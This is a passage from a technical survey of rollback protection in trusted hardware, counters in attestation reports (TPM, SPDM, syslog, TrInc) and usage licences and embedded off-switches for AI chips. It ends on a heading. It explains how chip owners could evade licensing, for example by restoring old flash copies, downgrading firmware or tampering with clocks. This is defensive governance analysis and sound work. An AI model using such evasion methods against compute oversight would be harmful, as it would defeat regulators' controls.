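Nimble keeps running if a minority of its endorsers crash, such as one of three. If a majority crash, nobody can produce a valid receipt again and the service stops permanently. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers keep their own snapshots of the latest entries and agree to restart from one if this happens. Recent updates might be lost, but the provider couldn't restart from an old snapshot without the customer's consent.

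Nimble handled about 50,000 requests a second, with a median delay under 2.5 milliseconds, when it used three endorsers in separate data centres and an in-memory store. These figures are a best case because the store was not replicated. With Microsoft's replicated Azure Table storage, each append took 30 to 40 milliseconds, and throughput peaked at about 2,600 appends a second.

Applications also need changes. Angel and colleagues spent three person-months adapting HDFS, a file system for large data sets. To run faster, their version appended a digest only once every 100 operations, which left a window of tens of milliseconds in which a host could undo completed work.

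Angel and colleagues use Signal's limit on PIN guesses as an example of what Nimble could protect, and say that Signal saves its guess count to storage. Connell and colleagues, several of whom work at Signal, write that the service has kept its data in enclave memory since its first version. A rollback attack would work on a service that saves its count to disk, but apparently not on Signal's.

Whether Nimble offers recovery depends on what the application puts in the ledger. Chu and colleagues classify it as rollback-resistant. This seems right if an entry contains the application's whole state, because the endorsers hold the latest entry in memory. If the entry contains only a digest and the host has deleted the latest data, the application can detect the loss but can't recover the data.

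### Rollbaccine: copying the disk

Chu and colleagues built Rollbaccine to provide recovery without changing the application. It sits in the Linux kernel, between the file system and the disk, and copies every disk write to one or more backup machines, which also run in TEEs.

Waiting for the backups after every write would be slow, so Rollbaccine makes programs wait only after writes that must survive a crash. Programs already identify these writes to the operating system. A database, for example, waits for the disk before it confirms a payment, but not for most other writes. Rollbaccine copies the other writes to the backups in the background. An ordinary disk may lose those writes in a crash anyway, so the program gets the same guarantee as before.

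Rollbaccine numbers the writes and keeps a hash of every disk block in protected memory, on the backups as well as on the main machine. After a crash, recovery works like this:

1. The restarted machine gets a new identity and joins a new group that excludes its former self, so an older instance can't continue alongside it.
2. It contacts the surviving machines and picks the one with the highest write number.
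3. It copies that machine's hashes and checks its own disk against them.
4. It replaces every block that doesn't match with the backup's copy.

The application then starts as it would after an ordinary crash. With f + 1 machines in total, Rollbaccine can restore the data if the attacker has rolled back no more than f of them. If the attacker controls all of them, the restarted machine can't find a surviving member of the group and stops, so Rollbaccine still detects the attack. Putting a backup in another company's cloud protects against a provider that attacks all its own machines, but each confirmed write then waits for a longer network trip.

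With one backup, Rollbaccine reduced the throughput of the PostgreSQL database by 15% and increased its latency by 19%. The worst result was a 71% drop in throughput on a simulated mail server that constantly waits for the disk. On write operations in HDFS, Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as Nimble, but only when Nimble appended a digest after every operation. Batching operations narrows this gap but leaves a window in which they are vulnerable to rollback.

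Recovery is slower. After Chu and colleagues overwrote 100 megabytes of a 600-gigabyte disk, copying the hashes took 11 seconds and checking the disk took about 395 seconds, in addition to the time to restart the machine. Restoring the entire disk would add 32 minutes.

Rollbaccine can't protect a password checker that answers before its guess count has reached the disk. An attacker only has to cut the power after the answer and before the count is saved, and the guess is lost without any rollback.

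### A smaller record for a whole file system

*Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) presents ShieldZFS, an extension of the existing ZFS file system that also leaves applications unchanged but replicates much less. ShieldZFS sends a few hundred bytes of hashes to a replicated registry whenever an application asks to make its data permanent. The registry accepts only one active session per file system, so a clone can't write to a second branch while the first instance continues.

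An update to the registry takes 0.68 milliseconds, and ShieldZFS adds less than 10% overhead for most workloads. However, it only detects rollbacks. If the disk doesn't match the registry after a restart, ShieldZFS stops, and the owner has to decide whether to restore a backup and accept the loss of recent updates.

The systems differ mainly in how much they copy, which determines what they can restore:

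| System | What it replicates | What it survives | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVR3, per cluster | All data, in memory | Two crashed servers | Three crashed servers |
| Nimble, three endorsers | Latest ledger entries | One crashed endorser | Two crashed endorsers |
| Rollbaccine, one backup | All disk writes | Rollback of either machine | Rollback of both machines |
| ShieldZFS | Hashes of the file system | A crash that leaves the disk intact | A stale or missing disk |

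### When the owner wants the old state back

Rollback is legitimate when administrators restore a backup or return to an earlier software release because a new one has failed. A program that checks a counter cannot distinguish this from an attack, because the old release has an old number.

An administrator could get around the check by having the program reseal the old release under the current number. But Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, point out that the administrator has to choose the release from a list, which is also in storage that the host controls. The host could supply an outdated list with a genuine old seal to trick the administrator into restoring a version with a known security flaw.

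Their system, REBOUND, treats an authorised rollback as a new step forward. The old content returns under a new, higher counter value, with a pointer to the version it came from. A log entry records the request and can include who made it and why. A single top hash covers the list of versions, the list of snapshots and the log, and REBOUND seals this hash together with the counter. An authorised rollback and an attack then leave different records:

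| Event | Counter | Live release | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator installs release A | 10 | A | Update |
| Administrator installs release B | 11 | B | Update |
| Administrator restores release A | 12 | A | Rollback to version 10, with reason |
| Host supplies the state sealed at 10 | 12 | A | None: REBOUND rejects it, since 10 is not 12 |

The software in versions 10 and 12 is identical, but only version 12 has the current number and a log entry that explains it. REBOUND can also mark a release as permanently withdrawn. The latest seal covers this mark, so the host can't hide it by supplying an older list.

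After a crash, REBOUND raises the counter by two, a technique it takes from Ariadne. If the counter was at 12, it goes to 14, which invalidates any half-finished state that an attacker had prepared for 13. A verifier who saw only the counter values would notice a small jump, even if the crash was accidental.

REBOUND added about 10 seconds to a 220-second build of the SQLite database and less than a second to rollbacks that took about 20 seconds in total. It still needs a trusted counter from a TPM or an outside service.

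It also can't stop an authorised administrator from ordering a harmful rollback. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring approval from two of three people for the most destructive commands, but leave such policies to future work. The log would record the reason the administrator gave, which might not be the real one. On a governed chip, the administrator would probably work for the owner, so permission to restore an old usage record would have to come from someone else.

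## Counters and sequence numbers in attested reports

A counter can help a remote verifier only if the device includes its value in a signed report. Report formats differ in what the number counts and when it resets to zero, so the conclusions a verifier can draw from a missing or repeated number depend on the format.

### TrInc: a meaning for missing numbers

The TrInc module that ran on Memoir was based on an earlier design for dedicated hardware. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) describes a small device, called a trinket, that contains little more than a counter and a signing key. It could plug into a USB port, because it does not need to inspect the computer it serves. The trinket is meant to prevent equivocation, which means making conflicting statements to different parties.

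Each signed statement ties the counter's old and new values to the hash of a message, as in the Memoir version. It also identifies the trinket and the counter. The trinket keeps a copy of the statement in a short queue.

The host proposes the counter's new value, which must be at least the current value and may exceed it by more than one. A statement that moves the counter from 5 to 9 ties the message to 9. Levin and colleagues write that such a statement covers the interval (5, 9], which excludes 5 and includes 9, and that no two statements from one counter cover overlapping intervals. The trinket therefore has never tied a message to 6, 7 or 8 on that counter and will not do so later.

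An ordinary numbered log gives no such assurance, because each signed entry contains only its own number. Suppose a verifier has entry 5 and then receives entry 9:

| Statements received | What the verifier knows about 6 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary log: 5, then 9 | The device may have signed them, lost them or skipped them |
| TrInc: 4 to 5, then 5 to 9 | The trinket tied no message to them |
| TrInc: 4 to 5, then 8 to 9 | At least one signed statement is missing |

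In the last case, the counter moved from 5 to 8, so there must be a statement the verifier has not seen. In the second case, nothing is missing from the signed record, but the device may still have done work that it never sent to the trinket for signing, or that was signed with another counter.

Levin and colleagues list four ways the guarantee could fail: the counter decreases, someone breaks the cryptography, two counters share an identity, or two trinkets share one. To keep counter identities unique, each trinket has another counter that records how many counters it has created. If a host deletes counter 3 and creates another, the new one starts at 0 but has a new identity.

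Levin and colleagues show that a trinket that signs n messages needs at least log₂(n) bits of memory that survives a power cut. With less, it would have fewer than n possible states, so it would have to sign two different messages while in the same state. Its state when signing the second would hold no record of the first, and a host could obtain conflicting statements. One million reports need only 20 bits, but a device with no persistent memory cannot prevent this across restarts.

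If the power fails after the counter increments but before the host saves the statement, even an honest host cannot account for that number. Anyone checking the sequence may suspect that the host had shown the statement to somebody else. The queue is meant to prevent this by holding a fixed number of recent statements, perhaps ten, which the host can collect after the power returns.

An unbroken sequence does not guarantee complete contents either. Levin and colleagues give an example from BitTorrent, a file-sharing system where users exchange pieces of a file. Mallory receives piece A and signs a statement that she has one piece, A. After receiving B and C, she signs a statement that she has two pieces, B and C. She has signed only one statement for each number, but she has hidden A from the people who gave her B and C. Requiring each statement to include the last piece received prevents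 this.

### What a nonce proves

A trinket can also sign a statement without advancing its counter. The old and new values are then equal, and the trinket signs them together with a nonce from the verifier.

Suppose the verifier sends a random nonce at 10:00:00 and receives a valid statement at 10:00:02, with the counter at 36. The trinket must have signed the statement within those two seconds, since it did not have the nonce earlier. The verifier can now request every statement up to 36 and check that none are missing.

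Levin and colleagues use this method to simplify PeerReview, a system in which machines called witnesses check whether another machine has followed its program. If a witness has checked log entries up to 30, it sends that number and a nonce. The machine being checked returns a fresh statement showing 36, together with entries 31 to 36. The witness runs the same program on those entries and compares the results. The original PeerReview also required participants to forward messages to one another's witnesses to expose conflicting logs, which TrInc makes unnecessary.

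If a verifier sends two nonces a day apart and the signed reports contain no counter, it learns the chip's state only at those two moments. The chip could be idle both times and busy in between. A signed counter also shows how many events happened between the two reports, but not when they happened. If it rises from 30 to 36, the six events may have happened within a minute or been spread across the day.

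The host can also get a signature immediately and delay the reply. If the reply to a nonce sent at 10:00 arrives at 10:30, the signed value may be almost half an hour old. A short deadline limits this delay, but an honest device on a poor network is more likely to miss it. The nonce must also be unpredictable, because a host that could guess a future nonce could get the reply signed in advance.

### Reset counts in TPM quotes

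A TPM quote is a signed copy of selected platform configuration registers, which record hashes of the software that a machine has started. It includes the verifier's nonce. In TPM 2.0, it also includes four fields about the TPM's own history. Arch Linux's *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the manual page for a command that reads these fields, defines them as follows:

- *Clock*: how long the TPM has had power since someone last cleared it, in milliseconds.
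- *Reset count*: the number of TPM resets since it was last cleared.
- *Restart count*: the number of shutdown commands, or signals that begin a special measured launch, since the last reset or clear.
- *Safe*: "yes" if the TPM has never reported a higher clock value than the current one.

An ordinary reboot resets the TPM and raises the reset count by one. Sleep and hibernation preserve some of the TPM's state, so they affect the restart count instead. The restart count returns to zero at every reboot, so a verifier that treated every drop as suspicious would raise constant false alarms.

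Clearing a TPM removes its owner's keys and settings, and people do it for ordinary reasons such as selling a computer. In TPM code hosted by Android, clearing sets the clock and both counts to zero and the safe flag to "yes", so the next quote may look like one from a new machine. The flag can't be used to detect the clear, because it covers only clock values reported since then.

After a sudden power cut, the clock resumes from its last saved value, whereas an orderly counter skips ahead. The clock may therefore repeat times it has already reported. The safe flag stays "no" until the clock has passed any value it could have reported before the cut, so a verifier that checks the flag can recognise this kind of innocent drop in the clock value.

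### Two quotes a day apart

Suppose a verifier requests a quote from the same machine at 09:00 on Monday and again at 09:00 on Tuesday. Both quotes contain the correct nonce, and the same TPM key has signed them:

| Field | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 500 hours | 521 hours |
| Reset count | 40 | 42 |
| Restart count | 3 | 0 |
| Safe | Yes | Yes |

The obvious conclusion is that the machine rebooted twice. There is another possibility, which is that someone cleared the TPM and then rebooted the machine 42 times. That would be feasible within a day, but clearing also sets the clock to zero, and the clock could then have reached at most 24 hours by Tuesday. A reading of 521 hours seems to rule this out. (The TPM's owner can set the clock forward, however, so the reading is not conclusive against a determined owner.)

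The clock advanced by 21 hours in a 24-hour day. The machine may have been off for three hours, or a power cut may have set the clock back. The quotes do not show when the reboots happened or what caused them. An update might have needed two reboots, or the machine might have crashed twice.

The two quotes also leave one complete session unobserved. Monday's quote describes the session with reset count 40, and Tuesday's describes the session with reset count 42. A reboot erases the platform configuration registers, so neither quote describes session 41. That session could have lasted two minutes during an update or most of the 21 hours, and the machine could have run different software during it. In general, if the reset count rises by n between two quotes, n − 1 whole sessions have no quote.

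Even the sessions with quotes are only partly covered. The machine could have started new software on Monday after the verifier received its quote, and the next reboot would have erased the record of that software too.

A verifier could reduce this uncertainty by requiring a quote soon after every boot. It would then expect quotes with reset counts of 41 and 42, and a missing quote for 41 would identify the session the operator needs to explain. Each quote would show which software had started by the time the quote was made, but not how long the session lasted or what the software did later.

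### Boot counts in the Entity Attestation Token

TPM quotes have their own format. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a common format for reports from many kinds of device, including phones and network equipment. A token is a signed set of claims, each giving one piece of information about the device.

The standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), includes claims for the boot count, the time since the last boot, the time the device made the token, and a boot seed. The boot count rises each time the device starts, so it requires persistent storage. The boot seed is a new value created at each boot, which lets a verifier distinguish reports from different sessions.

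The boot count and boot seed are more useful together. If two tokens have a boot count of 12 and the same seed, they probably come from the same session. If the seeds differ, the device has used the same count for two boots. The count may have returned to an earlier value, two copies of the device's software may be running, or a memory chip may be faulty.

The time since boot also helps to date the last restart. If a fresh token arrives at 09:00 with an uptime of two hours, the device last booted at about 07:00. The verifier cannot date earlier boots unless it has tokens from those sessions.

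A common format does not make the boot count trustworthy. One manufacturer might store it in protected hardware and another in an ordinary file that the host can replace with an old copy, yet the resulting tokens could look identical. Devices also differ in how a factory reset or a replacement circuit board affects the count. A verifier would need this information from the manufacturer before treating a drop in the count as evidence of tampering.

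### Numbered events in SPDM

DMTF, an industry body for computer management standards, publishes the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, which lets components such as processors, drives and accelerators prove their identity and report their firmware. Version 1.3 defines a way for one component to notify another when something changes.

The sender must not send any events until the recipient has opened a secure session and subscribed to the types of event it wants. Events within a session are numbered consecutively from 0, and the recipient acknowledges the events it receives.

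If the sender loses some events, for example because it lacks the resources to keep them, it sends a lost-event notice. The notice contains the number of the last event that the recipient acknowledged and the number of the last event lost. If these are 5 and 9, events 6 through 9 are missing. The sender should keep sending the notice until the recipient acknowledges it. If the sender can't track which events it has lost, it fills both fields with the highest possible value, which indicates that events are missing but not how many.

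This notice is more informative than an unexplained gap because the device reports the loss, but it does not identify the lost events. A notice can also mean that an event was too large for the recipient to accept, in which case the device may not have lost any events through a fault.

The numbers identify events only within one session. Two components can have several sessions open at once, each with its own event 0, so a verifier cannot assume that two events with that number are duplicates. A dropped connection also leads to a new session and a new series of numbers. Depending on the session's settings, a change to the component's measurements, such as one caused by a firmware update, can also end the session. The sender must end the session if the numbers reach their maximum.

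The event types that DMTF defines do not record how much work a chip has done. They cover lost events, changes to measurements, pending changes, and changes to certificates. Manufacturers and other standards bodies can add their own types, so a chipmaker could define an event for the start or end of a job.

The recipient of those events might be software on the chip owner's own server, which could acknowledge every event but forward only some to an outside verifier. The verifier could prevent this by holding the other end of the secure session itself, or by having a trusted enclave hold it. A recording of the session probably wouldn't convince anyone else, because both ends have the keys that protect its messages.

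SPDM 1.3 also allows a component to keep a log of firmware loads, updates, configuration changes and system status. DMTF's *SPDM 1.3 Features* (2023) describes an accompanying hash that the component extends with each new entry, just as a TPM extends a platform configuration register. If the host removes or changes an entry before passing on the log, the log no longer matches the hash. A mismatch may also occur without tampering. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) lists a clarification in version 1.3.3 that the log and hash may differ. One possible cause is that the component adds an entry after the verifier reads the log but before it reads the hash.

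### Session and message numbers in signed syslog

Syslog is a common system for sending event messages from computers and network equipment to a central collector. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) specifies how a device can sign these messages after sending them. The device periodically sends a signature block containing the hashes of up to 99 earlier messages and a single signature.

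Each block has three numbers that help to establish the order of events:

- The *reboot session number* should rise every time the signing device reboots.
- The *block number* starts at 0 in each session and counts the signature blocks sent.
- The *message number* starts at 1 in each session and identifies the first message whose hash is in the block.

Suppose the device sends 60 messages in session 7, along with three blocks, each containing the hashes of 20 messages. If message 33 goes missing, the collector still has that message's hash from the second block, so it knows which message is missing and can check a copy that arrives later. If the second block goes missing instead, the collector sees the block number go from 0 to 2. It has messages 21 to 40 but cannot verify them unless the device resends the block.

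A reboot can hide what was lost at the end of the previous session. If a device sends messages 61 to 70 in session 7 and crashes before signing them, the next block belongs to session 8 and starts with message 1. Nothing in session 8 shows that session 7 reached message 70 rather than 60, so if the network or the host also dropped the ten messages, the collector cannot tell that they existed. In Kelsey and colleagues' example settings, a device signs its messages within 30 or 300 seconds, which roughly limits how much a single crash can hide. They warn that frequent reboots may make it impossible to verify the order of messages.

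Whether a gap in session numbers indicates a missing session depends on how the device chooses the numbers. If it adds one at each reboot, a jump from 7 to 9 suggests that the collector received nothing from session 8. But Kelsey and colleagues also allow a device to use the time in seconds since the start of 1970. Session numbers then rise by varying amounts, so the collector can't tell from them whether a whole session is missing.

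A device that can't guarantee a rising session number must always use 0. Every reboot then produces another message 1 in session 0, so even a device that is working correctly will repeatedly send different messages with the same session and message numbers. Gaps can also be harmless if a device sends different kinds of message to different collectors but signs them as one group, because each collector then receives hashes for messages it was never supposed to receive.

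Signed syslog does not require a TEE or a hardware counter. If the signing key is in ordinary software, the host controls it and can sign a new history with no gaps in the sequence numbers, provided that no collector already has the old one.

The numbers in these formats behave as follows:

| Number | What advances it | What restarts it | Innocent cause of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrInc counter | The host requests a higher value | Nothing; a new counter has a new identity | Power cut before the host saves a statement |
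| TPM reset count | A reboot | Clearing the TPM | Preparing a computer for a new owner |
| TPM restart count | Sleep or hibernation, among other events | A reboot or clearing the TPM | Any reboot |
| EAT boot count | A boot | Depends on the device | Possibly a repair or factory reset |
| SPDM event number | An event | A new session | Lost connection or firmware update |
| Syslog session number | A reboot | Reaching its maximum | Use of the time as the number |
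| Syslog message number | A message | A reboot | Network loss or a crash |

### GPU attestation reports

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs use SPDM for attestation and return signed measurements of their firmware and configuration. SPDM leaves much of the choice of measurements to the manufacturer. A measurement can contain raw data as well as a hash, so a manufacturer could include a lifetime count of resets or completed jobs, but the standard does not require any number that survives a restart. NVIDIA's use of SPDM therefore does not show whether its reports in 2026 contain a persistent counter. A verifier would need the detailed report layout for the particular GPU and firmware version, and could rely on a counter only if that layout includes one.

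NVIDIA's management software can display memory error totals that are stored on the board and persist across restarts. But the host controls the operating system and driver that deliver these totals, so it could change them before they reach a remote verifier. The totals are attested only if the GPU includes them in the data it signs with the verifier's nonce.

The reset count in a server's TPM can't fill this gap. The TPM is separate from the GPU, and an operator may be able to reset the GPU without rebooting the server. An operator could also move the GPU to a server with a different TPM. The verifier could follow a persistent counter through such a move only if the counter were tied to the GPU's identity.

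Even a signed total of memory errors would be a poor measure of how much a GPU has been used. A GPU could complete a long training job without any errors, and a faulty one could record many during a short test.

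## Usage licences for AI chips

Under offline licensing, a chip would work only if its owner kept supplying signed permissions from the regulator. The regulator could therefore stop a chip by withholding permission, whereas a signed report only provides information about the chip. Aarne and colleagues, and Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposed the idea in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips already sold.

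### How a chip uses a licence

Each licence is a small file that names one chip, gives the licence its own number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks of the processor's internal clock. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long it runs. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then works as follows:

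1. At start-up, it looks in its non-volatile memory for a licence.
2. It checks the signature, the chip's name and the allowance. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the licence number, then adds the allowed cycles to a meter.
4. It runs normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

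The chip records the number before adding the cycles for the same reason an enclave raises its counter before paying out money.

The meter resets to zero when the power goes off, so the owner loses whatever was left on the current licence. This is wasteful, but it is safer than saving the remaining allowance in ordinary memory, because the owner could then restore an earlier, larger value.

### Running twice on one licence

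The scheme depends on the record of used licences. Suppose a chip keeps that record in standard flash memory, which other equipment can usually write to, and the highest number it has used is 11. The owner copies the memory, installs licence 12, runs the chip until the licensed cycles run out, and then writes the old copy back. Because 12 is higher than the recorded 11, the chip accepts licence 12 again. The owner can repeat this to keep using one licence indefinitely.

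Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the record containing 11 is genuine and its signature stays valid. The seal on an old copy of an enclave's state stays valid in the same way.

Old firmware presents the same problem, because a version released before licensing existed still carries the chipmaker's valid signature and would run the chip without requiring a licence. Chips with firmware rollback protection store a minimum version number that can only go up. Petrie suggests that regulators use attestation to check that owners have raised it. Even then, the chip will run any signed version at or above the minimum, so a flaw in one release can be exploited on any chip until its owner raises the minimum above that release.

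### Three ways to prevent reuse

The most convenient remedy is rewritable memory that only the chip can change. It could hold both the highest licence number and the remaining allowance, so the owner would lose nothing in a power cut. Licence numbers would need one write a week, so the wear that limited TPM and SGX counters would hardly matter. But current AI chips may not have such memory to spare. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its H100 has firmware rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that the chip has some secure non-volatile memory, but it is unclear how much of that memory is free.

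An eFuse is a cruder form of memory, a tiny element that the chip can burn only once, permanently. Nobody can then restore an old copy without physically repairing the chip, but each burnt fuse leaves one fewer for later licences.

The last remedy needs no record. At each start-up, the chip generates a request containing a nonce, and the owner passes the request to the regulator. The regulator signs an authorisation for that request, which lets the chip run for a fixed number of operations before it needs a new one. An old authorisation contains an old nonce, so the chip rejects it. A server could immediately sign requests from chips the regulator has already approved.

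| Remedy | What the chip must remember | When it needs the regulator | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected rewritable memory | Highest licence number used | When licences run low | Existing chips may lack it |
| Fuses | Fuses burnt so far | When licences run low | Each fuse works once |
| Nonce at each start | Nothing after power-off | At every start, and when the allowance runs out | No reply means no restart |

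With a nonce, the owner also can't store permissions for future start-ups, since nobody knows the future nonces. A data centre recovering from a power cut therefore has to wait for the regulator's server, whereas ordinary licences can be obtained in advance.

### The fuse budget

Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. The chip has to burn at least one of them for every licence, just as Ariadne has to flip at least one bit for every update. A hundred fuses can therefore record at most 100 licences. Writing the number in binary doesn't raise this limit, because going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, and the last digit can't go back to 0 once the chip has burnt its fuse.

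The licence in Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second, an assumed but realistic speed, it lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 days.

A hundred such licences last 772 days, or a little over two years. To get five years out of 100 fuses, each licence has to last about 18 days, which means roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles. The result changes a great deal with the number of spare fuses:

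| Spare fuses | Chip's life with 7.7-day licences | Licence length for a five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 days | 183 days |
| 50 | 1.1 years | 37 days |
| 100 | 2.1 years | 18 days |
| 300 | 6.3 years | 6 days |

Longer licences use fewer fuses, but a regulator's decision to cut off a chip takes longer to have effect. If the chip has just started an 18-day licence, it can run for another 18 days after the decision. With only ten fuses, the delay could be six months.

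These figures also assume that the chip never loses power. Each power-off ends the current licence, and the next start burns another fuse. If an operator switched a chip off every ten days, its 100 fuses would last 1,000 days instead of five years, however long the licences were. For a chip that needs frequent maintenance, the number of restarts may matter more than the number of cycles.

### Reading the licence numbers

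Suppose a chip's attested report gives 11 as the highest licence number it has used, and the next report gives 15. The chip has not necessarily used four licences. It accepts any number above its record, so the owner may have installed 15 first, which made 12, 13 and 14 worthless. The design allows such jumps. (If the chip simply burns one fuse for each number, however, the jump costs four fuses, so a regulator would do better to issue and track consecutive numbers.)

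A high number of used licences is also weak evidence of heavy use, because a chip loses its unused allowance at power-off. A chip that restarts five times in a day uses five licences that day. Multiplying the number of used licences by 10¹⁵ therefore gives only an upper limit on the cycles the chip has run, provided that nobody has reused a licence.

If the regulator has issued licences up to number 20 and the chip's record stays at 12, the chip may have been idle, or the owner may be saving the other eight licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Either way, the owner holds enough licences to run the chip for about 62 days. The regulator can limit this reserve by capping unused licences, without working out the owner's motive. Petrie suggests requiring attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before it gets more. The owner can't get round the cap by pretending to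 use a licence, because the chip won't accept that licence again once it has recorded the number.

A third explanation for a low number is that the chip is reusing a licence. A chip that keeps running on licence 12 will report 12 each time, as will a chip that is switched on only now and then and does little. Two reports with the same number are therefore normal in an honest system, but a successful rollback would also produce them. The verifier has to know where the chip stores the number. If it is stored in fuses, reuse would require a physical attack or a firmware flaw, but a number stored in ordinary flash is very weak evidence of how much the chip has run.

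If a chip keeps its counter in fuses, a drop in the reported count from 12 to 9 would suggest a fault, tampering, or a report from a different chip. If the counter is in flash, the drop might only mean that the owner restored an old copy and reported before the count had returned to 12.

Owners might interfere with the signal wires to make the chip count too few cycles, as well as attacking the record of usage. Petrie proposes comparing several clocks and discarding the licence's remaining allowance if their readings differ. But an accidental clock fault would then use up the licence too.

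### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

A firmware-based system has a few critical points that a physical attacker can target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design for future chips that would spread the licence check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

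Each block generates its own nonce, and the authoriser returns a signed licence for it. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, and while it is zero, the block stops the operation it controls.

This removes the need for a persistent counter. An old licence won't work because the block has a new nonce, and there is no saved allowance to restore. Security depends on the nonces never repeating. Petrie considers a million chips, each with a thousand blocks, and each block receiving two licences a day for five years. That comes to 3.65 × 10¹² licences, although the paper gives a figure ten times as large, apparently because of an arithmetic error. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶. An attacker would have a better chance by interfering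 with the random number generator, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

However, the chip no longer has a record of its past. The authoriser can count the licences it has signed, but if it loses its list of them, nobody can reconstruct the list by examining the chip. The list also doesn't show whether the chip used its full allowance before it lost power.

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that chips can keep working through a network failure. But if the power also fails while the network is down, every block starts again at zero and rejects its last licence. The owner then has to get new nonces out and new licences in by another route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device.

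Some blocks could use a counter to guard against a faulty random number generator. Such a block would form each nonce from its own identity and a count of the licences it has used. It would store the count in antifuses, which start unconnected and become permanently connected when the chip applies a high voltage. Daily licences for five years need 1,826 bits, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000 per block. Designers of a new chip can include that many from the start instead of relying on a hundred spare ones.

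Petrie notes that antifuses have their own weakness, because the high voltage comes from outside the block and an attacker might disable its source. The count would then not change, so the block would reuse the same nonce and accept the old licence again. The block could presumably prevent this by checking that the antifuse had changed before raising the allowance.

Another variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, chosen by a nonce. After about 100 licences, an owner who had recorded them all might know half the secret and have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new licence. At one guess a second, trying every possibility would take about a year. The estimate assumes monthly licences and few restarts, because each restart requires another licence, which reveals more of the secret.

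The circuits would be small. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Getting chipmakers to include them would be harder. Petrie presents a design, not a tested chip, and notes that new hardware takes years to develop and longer to replace what is already in use.

### What chipmakers ship and what US law requires

As of early December 2026, no chipmaker appears to sell AI chips with usage licences of either kind. The closest system in use checks chips' locations. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It estimates their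 location from server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That may be enough to tell which country a chip is in. A location check doesn't measure how much the chip has computed, and it needs only a fresh answer from the right chip, not a persistent counter.

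US law does not yet require usage licences or location checks on AI chips. It does require export licences for some sales, but these are legal permissions, not files that a chip counts down. Martin reports that under rules the Commerce Department issued in November, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

That could change under a bill called the Chip Security Act. It would have the Commerce Department make rules for keeping track of exported AI chips, either by locating them or by monitoring inventories. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the requirement may soon become law,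 though it had not by 4 December.

Even then, the chip itself might not have to change. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", and periodic on-site audits count as one. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

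The Chip Security Act probably won't lead to compulsory offline licensing. On its page *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chip that halts without a licence seems to fit that description. The group says that the bill forbids such mechanisms, but under the quoted clause the bill only doesn't require them, so a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily. The clause comes from the 2025 text, and the final version may differ.

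The industry has questioned whether even location tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

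## Workload logs for AI chips

A usage licence limits how long a chip can run, but gives the regulator little information about what the chip computed. Workload logs would supply that information by having hardware record a chip's work for an outside party to check later. One of the two most detailed designs stores the evidence on the chip until the check, while the other sends a fingerprint of the evidence out of the building almost immediately.

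### A guarantee processor beside the chip

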